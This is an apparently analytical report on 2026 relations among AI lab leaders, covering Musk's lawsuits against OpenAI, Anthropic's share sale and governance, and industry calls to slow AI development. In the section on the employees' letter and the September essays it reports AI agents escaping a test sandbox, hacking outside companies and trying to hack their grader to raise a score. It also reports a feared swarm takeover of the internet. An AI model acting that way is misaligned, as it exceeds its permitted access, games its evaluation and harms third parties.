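Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge". An appeal normally has to wait until the trial court resolves the whole case, and the May trial covered only a few of Musk's claims. Molo said he expected to ask the court for permission to appeal before it resolved the other claims and OpenAI's counterclaims.

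Musk is not known to have appealed the dismissal by December 2026, and no settlement or ruling on OpenAI's counterclaims has been reported. An appeal looks unlikely to succeed. Gonzalez Rogers told his lawyers that the timing was a factual question, as Goldman noted, and appeals courts are much more reluctant to overturn findings of fact than rulings on law.

### The other suits between Musk's companies and OpenAI

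xAI did file an appeal against OpenAI in July 2026, but in a separate case about trade secrets. It had sued in September 2025, claiming that OpenAI hired its engineers and encouraged them to bring confidential information with them. Most of the later argument concerned one former senior engineer, Xuechen Li.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. On 15 June she dismissed the revised suit for good, saying it would be "futile" to continue, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). She found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any. At most, xAI had described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not theft of trade secrets under federal law. xAI filed its notice of appeal on 13 July, according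 to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court hours later to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs.

In another case, in a federal court in Texas, Musk's side claims that Apple's arrangement with OpenAI to build ChatGPT into the iPhone broke antitrust law. In September 2026 SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business was then called, settled with Apple but kept up its claims against OpenAI. OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine those claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that the judge refused. There is no known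 ruling on the remaining claims.

Apple in effect changed sides within a few months. It had been OpenAI's partner and co-defendant, but in July it sued OpenAI over Apple's trade secrets, and in September it ended its dispute with Musk. Each company's commercial interests at the time could fully explain these moves, which had nothing to do with old friendships and grudges among the founders of AI labs.

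### Whether a feud is evidence of a tight-knit class

As Semafor wrote, the lawsuit reveals a shared past, but it only adds detail to a well-known connection, since Musk and Altman founded OpenAI together.

It is harder to justify counting friendship and enmity as evidence for the same conclusion. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. In terms of odds,

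odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Musk's lawsuit is much more likely if AI leaders know one another than if they don't, so it supports that claim. It is evidence against the claim that they act together, because people who do usually settle their quarrels privately. If a public lawsuit were half as likely among people who act together as among people who don't, the suit would halve the odds that AI leaders act together.

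If one possible observation makes a claim more probable, another must make it less probable. If warm and hostile relations both count in favour of Semafor's thesis, only the absence of any relationship can count against it. Evidence that the leading labs' founders had never worked together, funded one another or shared early investors would therefore undermine the thesis.

The evidence in the Oakland case shows no sign that AI leaders coordinate, such as an agreement between labs not to hire each other's researchers. Musk tried to buy OpenAI against its leaders' wishes and, when that failed, asked a judge to remove them. OpenAI accused Musk of harassment and sought to hold him liable for it.

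Semafor's comparison to an aristocracy could still hold despite the feud, because a class can rule without cooperating. Noble families fought each other over land and titles for centuries while keeping everyone else out of power. The trial offers some support for this view, since Musk and Altman were fighting over which of a very few people would run OpenAI. But the comparison also depends on how well the class keeps outsiders from interfering, and outsiders mattered a good deal here. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's reorganisation and approved it only after negotiating changes, including provisions confirming that the nonprofit remained in control. Nine jurors and a judge then rejected the claims of Musk, the richest man in the world.

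Despite the lawsuit, Musk was still willing to work with rivals. He was renting computers to Anthropic as his case against OpenAI was ending, and in September 2026 he and Altman both backed a call to slow the development of AI.

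## New jobs at Google and Anthropic's share sale, June to November 2026

Hassabis ran Google DeepMind for eleven more weeks after the Financial Times reported his investment in Anthropic. In June two of Google's most prominent AI researchers left for its competitors, one of them for Anthropic. In August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, and on the same day Google announced that its chief scientist was leaving to start a company. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public, which put a market price on its early backers' stakes. Before the sale it had to explain in detail who controlled it.

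### Jumper's move to Anthropic

John Jumper announced on 19 June that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. He had led the work on AlphaFold with Hassabis, and the two shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. Noam Shazeer had left for OpenAI the day before Jumper's announcement (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Shazeer had been one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

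Hassabis publicly replied to Jumper that AlphaFold had "changed the world" (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). The tone was much friendlier than in December 2015, when Altman complained that DeepMind's people were cornering OpenAI's recruits at a conference.

Jumper's move gave Anthropic a senior scientist who had worked closely with Hassabis for years, which links the two labs more strongly than a small shareholding does. It is also evidence against any understanding between Hassabis and Amodei, since an agreement not to recruit each other's best people would have covered someone like Jumper. Nobody has reported that Hassabis encouraged him to go, and Google had good reason to want him to stay.

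### Hassabis gives up the chief executive's post

On 5 August Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs. He told staff that AGI was close and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, but not the title of chief executive. He became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Alphabet's shares fell by 4 or 5 percent that day.

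Accounts of the reasons differ in emphasis. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Semafor's technology editor that the change had been at least a year in the making and that nobody had forced him out. Such sources are often friends who want the departure to look good. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, adds that Hassabis found little satisfaction in being a technology executive and had been passing the work on Gemini to Kavukcuoglu. Axios reported that many employees were pushing back against management and that low morale was delaying the next model, Gemini 3.5 Pro.

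Both accounts could be true. Albergotti estimated that Google was then about six months behind the best models at coding. Google had largely closed that gap by November with its Gemini 4 models. A chief executive who preferred science had good reason to hand over a job that was increasingly about shipping products quickly.

If Semafor's sources are right, Kavukcuoglu's promotion to chief AI architect was part of a handover in which Hassabis was already giving up responsibilities. The Financial Times had instead presented the promotion in May as a sign of Hassabis's reach inside Google. Hassabis probably still had influence over his successor, who had been with him since DeepMind's early days, but he no longer made the daily decisions about Gemini.

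### Dean's new company

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years at the company to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Three other senior Google researchers joined him: Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Vinyals had been a vice president at DeepMind, and Le had co-founded Google Brain.

Discovery Loop, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' profit. Dean told The New York Times that, outside Google, the team might make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

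Google became a founding investor in Discovery Loop and its supplier of cloud computing, the same two roles it has at Anthropic. Once again, a group of colleagues had left a large AI organisation to start their own company with money and computers from one of the largest companies in the industry. Unlike Anthropic in 2021, Discovery Loop had the support of its founders' former employer from the first day, which was an advantage but also made it less independent.

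### What the moves did to the group of May 2026

Six of the ten possible pairs among Semafor's five men have personal ties, and none of these moves changes that count. A tie here is a fact about the past, so it remains when someone changes jobs. The count can rise but not fall, even when the people in it lose power, which is a weakness of judging an industry by its connections.

| Move | Who lost by it | Ties it added |
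|---|---|---|
| Jumper to Anthropic | Google DeepMind lost a leading scientist | A longtime colleague of Hassabis now worked for Amodei's company |
| Shazeer to OpenAI | Google lost a leader of its Gemini work | A former leader of Gemini now worked for Altman's company |
| Hassabis to chairman | Hassabis lost day-to-day control of a frontier lab | None, since Kavukcuoglu already worked with him |
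| Dean to Discovery Loop | Google lost its chief scientist and three senior colleagues | Google owned part of the new company and supplied its computers |

Semafor's argument had started with Hassabis, and the change in his role weakened the group most. In May he ran a frontier lab and owned, or had owned, part of a competitor. By the autumn he advised on strategy and science, while Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, neither of whom appears in Semafor's item, were in charge of Gemini. Suleyman had already lost charge of Copilot in March. Two of the group's five members therefore had less authority than at the start of the year, although each still knew the other four.

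Jumper's and Shazeer's moves made the industry more connected but not more coordinated. Both took years of experience at Google to direct competitors, which made it harder for Google to stay ahead.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November and listed on the Nasdaq the next day. According to its pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026), it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion. The banks that handled the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that the total had reached $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion.

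Seven suppliers bought another $26.0 billion of shares, all non-voting, in a private sale at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The two sales totaled $119.5 billion.

Anthropic's public offering was the largest in history, breaking the record that Musk's SpaceX had set about five months earlier, in June. SpaceX raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion once its banks had used their option to buy more shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

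News reports put Anthropic's value at very different figures, mainly because they counted different numbers of shares. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives $1.5 trillion. This fully diluted valuation includes shares that people have a right to obtain but do not yet own, and it implies about 18.1 billion shares. On the first day of trading, the price opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Cameron gives a value of more than $2 trillion at the peak and $1.27 trillion at the close, but the closing figure implies only about 13.1 billion shares. With 18.1 billion shares, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close, so its value fell by much less than the difference between Cameron's two figures.

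Employees' options and other awards, about 2.9 billion shares, probably make up more than half of the gap between the two counts. Much of the rest is likely to be shares that Amazon would get by converting its remaining notes. At $83 a share, Anthropic is worth about $1.08 trillion by the smaller count.

Each of the seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) points out that most of the public could not buy at the founders' price. Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 27 percent by 24 November, when the shares closed at $81.91. But sellers in an initial offering always get a price fixed before trading starts, so the founders received no special treatment in that respect. They also sold less than 2 percent of their holdings.

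### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only one. The table is based on Anthropic's October filing and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
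| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board, from a single share | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The Class F share lets the founders outvote everyone else whenever most of them agree, so four of the seven can settle any ordinary shareholder vote. If they cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The arrangement ends once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If the same majority rule applied to a group of three, two people could be enough to settle a vote.

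Unequal voting rights are common in the industry. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, counted 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, and 15 of them had more than one class of shares. Founders of such companies usually keep their votes only as long as they keep their special shares, but this limit does not apply to Anthropic's founders. Each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, which matches the figure in CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). Together they owned roughly 9 percent of the fully diluted company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, after which they would own less than 2 percent of the company but still hold 50.1 percent of the votes.

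The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to stop anyone, including the founders, from putting profit ahead of Anthropic's public purpose. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they elect and remove a majority of the directors. Since a board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, those directors could in principle remove Amodei. The founders can choose the other directors.

The trust had four trustees and one empty seat in October. Neil Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke once headed the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. None of them made a career in AI research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

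Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, also found in the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust is therefore an effective check only while the founders or a large part of the staff support it. In 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the return of their dismissed chief executive when nearly all of them threatened to leave. Anthropic's rules give its employees a formal role in such a dispute.

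A small, close group thus controls Anthropic, much as Semafor suggested. But its seven members are all colleagues at the company, and Amodei is the only one of Semafor's five men among them. Hassabis, Altman, Musk and Suleyman have no known vote that could change a decision there. Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of the company but have no ordinary votes.

### Whom the prospectus had to name

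Hassabis is not known to appear in Anthropic's prospectus, and US rules gave the company no evident reason to name him. A company that sells shares to the public must publish a table of the holdings of its directors, senior officers and anyone with more than 5 percent, according to an explanation the investment platform Allocations gave before the filing. The threshold applies to each class of voting shares, and at Anthropic's size a holding that large would be worth tens of billions of dollars. The company must also identify existing shareholders who sell in the offering.

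Hassabis was neither a director nor an officer of Anthropic, and an angel investor's stake would be far below 5 percent. He also did not sell shares in the offering. The seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares each, which accounts for all 23,648,646 shares sold by existing holders.

His name would therefore probably be absent whether he still owned shares or had sold them years before, so its absence is not evidence for either. Even Schmidt's much larger holding fell below the threshold. The public learned about that holding from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg six days before Anthropic filed.

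Early shareholders usually promise not to sell for some months after a listing, so if Hassabis still held shares on 18 November, he probably held them in December too.

### What Schmidt's 1 percent was worth

The Straits Times reported that Schmidt owned around 1 percent of Anthropic in October, before the company issued about 1.4 billion new shares. Those shares made up nearly 8 percent of the fully diluted total and would have reduced his stake to about 0.92 percent. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that stake would be worth about $13.8 billion, so the simpler estimate of $15 billion, based on 1 percent, is probably a little high.

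His sources may also have meant 1 percent of the shares then in existence, excluding employees' options. Lichtenberg's percentages for Amazon and Google appear to use this smaller count, since he values their combined 28 percent at just over $300 billion. On that basis Schmidt's shares would be worth closer to $10 billion. It is unclear whether Schmidt had sold any since 2021, and he declined to comment.

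Whichever figure is right, Schmidt paid very little for his stake. He put in tens of millions of dollars. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, spent more than $4.5 billion over three later rounds and also ended up with about 1 percent, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026). GIC paid at least 45 times as much as Schmidt because by then investors could see that Claude was selling.

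Schmidt no longer had a job at Google when he invested, so he did not face Hassabis's conflict.

### How a small early cheque could have grown

Hassabis's own gain remains unknown, but figures from Anthropic's later rounds allow a better estimate for the earlier hypothetical investor, who put $100,000 into the first round at a valuation of $461 million and never bought or sold again. The value of that stake at the 2026 offering would be

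*C* × (*V*<sub>1</sub> / *V*<sub>0</sub>) × *r*,

where *C* is the cheque, *V*<sub>0</sub> and *V*<sub>1</sub> are the valuations at the start and the end, and *r* is the fraction of the original percentage that survives dilution.

Anthropic's valuation rose about 3,250-fold, from $461 million to $1.5 trillion. Without dilution, a $100,000 investment would have grown to $325 million. Estimating *r* is the difficult part.

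Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024) gives a share price of $2.5656 for the first round and $30.0045 for January 2024, when the valuation was $18.1 billion. Dividing each valuation by the share price gives about 180 million shares in the first round and 603 million in January 2024. By then, the investor's percentage stake would have fallen to about 30 percent of its original size. The table's data on later rounds comes from KSL's *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*.

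| Stage | New money or shares | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to January 2024 | About 423 million shares | 0.298 |
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion at $61.5 billion | 0.943 |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion at $183 billion | 0.929 |
| Series G, early 2026 | $30 billion at $380 billion | 0.921 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion at $965 billion | 0.933 |
| Share sale, November 2026 | About 1.4 billion of 18.1 billion shares | 0.922 |

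Multiplying the numbers in the last column together gives *r* ≈ 0.21, so the hypothetical $100,000 would have become about $67 million. The earlier example assumed five rounds at 15 percent each, which left the investor with 0.44 of the original percentage. That figure is far too high.

Even $67 million is probably somewhat too high, because the later rows leave out shares that Anthropic gave to employees or issued to Amazon and Google for their notes. By the same method, a Series E investor would have made 18 times their money, but Le Fil IA reports that Notable Capital, a venture firm in that round, had made about 15 times on paper. Scaling the estimate down in proportion gives $56 million.

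Anthropic split its shares after the first round, so early investors ended up with many more of them than they had bought. Their gain was therefore larger than the 32 times suggested by comparing the first-round price of $2.57 with the offering price of $83.

At Notable's rate of return, $100,000 invested in March 2025 would have grown to about $1.5 million. That would have made little difference to Hassabis, who had sold DeepMind to Google.

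### Conflicts of interest

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, faced a similar conflict. He had backed Anthropic early, then agreed to set up what became Britain's AI Safety Institute at the request of then-Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Kornaraki reports that Hogarth sold his shares to take the job because he thought an official who oversees AI should have no financial interest in the companies. He most likely sold around June 2023, when the government announced his appointment, but he is not known to have given a date.

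Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in spring 2023. Based on the dilution estimates above, shares worth only $65,000 to $80,000 then would account for his missed gain of at least $10 million, so the sum he gave up probably looked small when he sold. Sunak, who had asked him to take the job, later became an adviser to Anthropic.

Hogarth worked for the public, and his institute was going to test models from Anthropic and its competitors, so companies and voters could reasonably have doubted his findings if he had kept the shares. Hassabis owed his loyalty to Google, which could agree to his investment. Google may have had no objection, since it was investing in Anthropic itself.

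No general rule in the United States or Britain obliges a company executive to sell shares in a competitor. Executives' main obligations are to disclose the interest to their employer and to stay out of decisions it might affect. Officers of a US company owe it a duty of loyalty, and a court can hold them liable if they secretly put their own interests first. Directors of a British company must avoid situations in which their interests might conflict with the company's, unless the other directors authorise them. This duty would apply to Hassabis for any period when he was a director of DeepMind's British company. Google's code of conduct, which already warned employees about investments in competitors, adds a contractual duty.

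None of these rules requires an executive to tell the public about a personal investment. US securities rules do require a listed company to disclose dealings above $120,000 in which a director, executive officer or large shareholder has a material interest. Alphabet's investments in Anthropic exceed that threshold, but the rules generally exempt an interest that comes only from owning less than 10 percent of the other company. Hassabis and Google could have followed every disclosure rule even though the public didn't learn of the stake until May 2026.

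If he still owned the shares, he had good reason to stay out of several decisions. One was whether Google should invest more in Anthropic, since new investment tended to raise the value of existing shares. Another was how to divide Google's TPU chips between DeepMind, which needed them for Gemini, and Anthropic, which rented them for Claude. He might also have had reason to stay out of the effort to keep Jumper, whose move helped Anthropic. There is no public evidence that he took part in the first two decisions or recused himself from any of the three. He has probably faced fewer such decisions since August, when his daily responsibility for Gemini ended.

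Selling early would have removed the conflict, but it would have meant giving up nearly all of the later gain. When Anthropic introduced Claude in March 2023, investors were paying $11.23 a share, by Notice's figures. At that price, the hypothetical $100,000 invested in 2021 would have been worth about $440,000. The same shares, kept until November 2026, would have been worth more than a hundred times that amount.

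## AI leaders acting together on safety, July to December 2026

In September 2026, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis publicly agreed within nine hours that AI development should slow down. This was the closest they had come to using their power together. How strongly the agreement shows them doing so depends on what each man promised, what he did afterwards and why he agreed.

### The employees' letter

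Staff at the leading labs acted first, publishing "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government, on 28 July. They asked the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means using AI systems to build better ones. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

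SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. They included senior figures such as Amodei, Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

The letter was not binding. In its company response, OpenAI said that the world might "at some point" need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work, but it gave no date or threshold. Mowshowitz, who quoted that statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that companies and governments had to prepare for cooperation in advance, because in an emergency they would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

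A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. That pause is a rare case of a lab slowing down, and OpenAI did it without any agreement with its competitors.

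### Nine hours in September

At 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis, by then chairman of Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

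Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in 2023, and he started xAI the same year despite supporting a slowdown. Berkowitz says Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which is true of the July letter but not of the 2023 call.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

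He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

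His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. Musk, Altman and Hassabis said they agreed but made no comparable commitment that day.

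Amodei acknowledged that the second step is limited, because Chinese labs will overtake American ones if the American labs slow down by more than their lead. In January, Hassabis had put that lead at perhaps six months. If he was right and the lead had not grown, the democracies could gain about six months on their own, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China.

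Suleyman joined the call two days later, telling Fortune that "now's the time for coordination", by which he meant that labs should disclose their models' capabilities to responsible outsiders. Microsoft published a code of conduct for its own models the same day. But Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief* that Suleyman would not say whether Microsoft was part of any coming safety pact. He also listed obstacles to embedding evaluators in the labs, such as finding a neutral party and deciding what the evaluators would do.

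### What brought them together

All five men Semafor named had now called for slower or more coordinated development within three days. Some evidence suggests that they had talked beforehand. Suleyman told Fortune that he and other lab chiefs had discussed safety and the pace of development for years. Altman had hinted at a coming collaboration between labs in an interview on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay appeared. Chief executives who already know each other can have such conversations more easily and act faster in a crisis.

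However, no published evidence shows that friendship or shared history led to the agreement. Musk and Altman endorsed the essay within 90 minutes of each other, four months after they had been opponents in court. Personal ties are also a poor guide to who opposed it. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, had worked with Musk at PayPal, yet he spent that Saturday arguing against a slowdown.

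The hacking incidents were a bigger reason for the leaders to act together. They had happened at several companies, and each leader could expect the public to blame the whole industry for the next one. On 9 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

Political pressure was growing too. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Trump was still applying little pressure. That weekend he called the doomsday scenarios exaggerated and blamed "negative forces".

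The leaders also had commercial motives, but these differed. Anthropic was ahead and about to sell shares, so a slowdown might have preserved its lead. OpenAI was behind, and Altman had just said that it would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Musk's company was renting computers to Anthropic and had reason to stay on good terms with it, but slower development could have reduced demand for those computers.

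### Why labs say they cannot slow down alone

Supporters of coordination argue that a lab in a race loses by slowing down unless its rivals do the same. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell of the example below, the first number is the outcome's value to lab A and the second is its value to lab B. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic argument.

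| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Lab A does better by racing whatever Lab B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing down together. A law that penalized racing by more than 1 would make slowing down the better choice for both.

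Labs could also cooperate without a law if they faced the same choice repeatedly. Suppose that each lab would respond to a broken promise by racing forever after. Keeping the promise would then earn 3 in every round, while breaking it would earn 4 once and 2 from then on. If a lab values each coming round at a fraction *δ* of the one before, keeping the promise pays when

3 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + 2*δ* / (1 − *δ*),

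which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.5. But this works only if each lab can see what the other is doing, which is a good argument for starting with embedded evaluators. It also fails if one broken promise could win the race for good, as a lab might hope if its AI were rapidly improving itself.

Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that a refusal would show they had made "just another bid for regulatory capture" or were playing election politics. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to write or enforce rules in its favour. Safety rules can protect the large labs that ask for them, because a start-up might struggle to pay for audits and legal staff that large labs can easily afford.

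His suspicion is reasonable, but his test is poor, because a lab that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down could still refuse to do so alone, for the reason the table shows. A better test would be whether the proposed rules fall mainly on the largest developers and whether someone independent enforces them. Amodei addressed his plan to frontier companies, which counts in his favour, though "frontier" would need a definition that excluded much smaller competitors. Sacks also argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei had already accepted that point in the essay, and it limits how long a slowdown could last but does not rule one out.

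In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but asked why anyone should let the industry regulate itself, particularly when Amodei, who proposed the plan, ran the company that was winning. Anthropic was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf's objection is strong against any private pact but weaker against Amodei's essay, which asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier lab.

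### What antitrust law allows

A private pact to slow down could also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements, mainly those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they did harm in the particular case. When competitors jointly produce less, buyers pay more or go without, and they can't buy elsewhere. Companies that break the law risk criminal fines and private lawsuits for three times the damage, and their executives can go to prison.

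If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to release stronger models before a certain date, customers could say that the three had limited output, or at least innovation. The US Justice Department brought a similar case in 1969, accusing the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

Supreme Court precedent would leave the labs little room to defend themselves by saying they had acted for safety. In 1978 the Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, so the engineers could not defend their rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful. The argument that an AI race is too dangerous to leave to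 competition is much like the society's.

The law still leaves room for a good deal of cooperation:

- Any lab may slow down by its own decision.
- Labs may jointly ask the government for a law that slows them all, even if they would profit from it. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying of this kind since 1961.
- Labs may develop safety tests and standards together and warn one another about security flaws. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such work against any harm to competition. The risk is lowest if each company still decides for itself what to release and when, and if the companies do not exchange prices or product plans.
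- Congress may exempt an agreement from antitrust law. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can also sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence if someone sues.

Informal approval from officials gives no such protection. In 1940 oil companies told the Supreme Court that the government had known about and encouraged their scheme to support gasoline prices. The Court held this irrelevant because Congress had set out how companies could obtain immunity, and the oil companies had not followed that procedure. A friendly administration might choose not to prosecute the labs, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue them.

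Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He had good reason to say so, which further weakens Sacks's challenge. Without the government, each lab could slow down on its own and hope the others followed, but a binding agreement between them would be legally dangerous.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September the government brought together six AI companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. His administration had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI that day. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

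Only two of the five men in Semafor's report signed. Altman was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference that day, Pichai represented Google instead of Hassabis, and Suleyman's employer, Microsoft, was not a party. Companies joined because they were important to the industry, and their leaders did not need to be close. This is better evidence that a few companies lead the industry than that its leaders act through personal ties.

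The companies accepted that those training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
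3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The signers also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Antitrust law generally permits such meetings, as long as the participants do not discuss prices or release dates. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, although four of the industry's leaders had called for such a limit 17 days earlier.

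Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. Ordinary law might give it a little force. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception if it misleads consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that lies to them about its safety controls. But someone would have to discover the breach and be willing to bring a case.

Government pressure helped produce the accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an administration under growing scrutiny after the hacking incidents and facing voter anger about data centres. In a poll taken that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good. Trump needed to be seen to act before the elections,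 while the companies had to avoid stricter measures.

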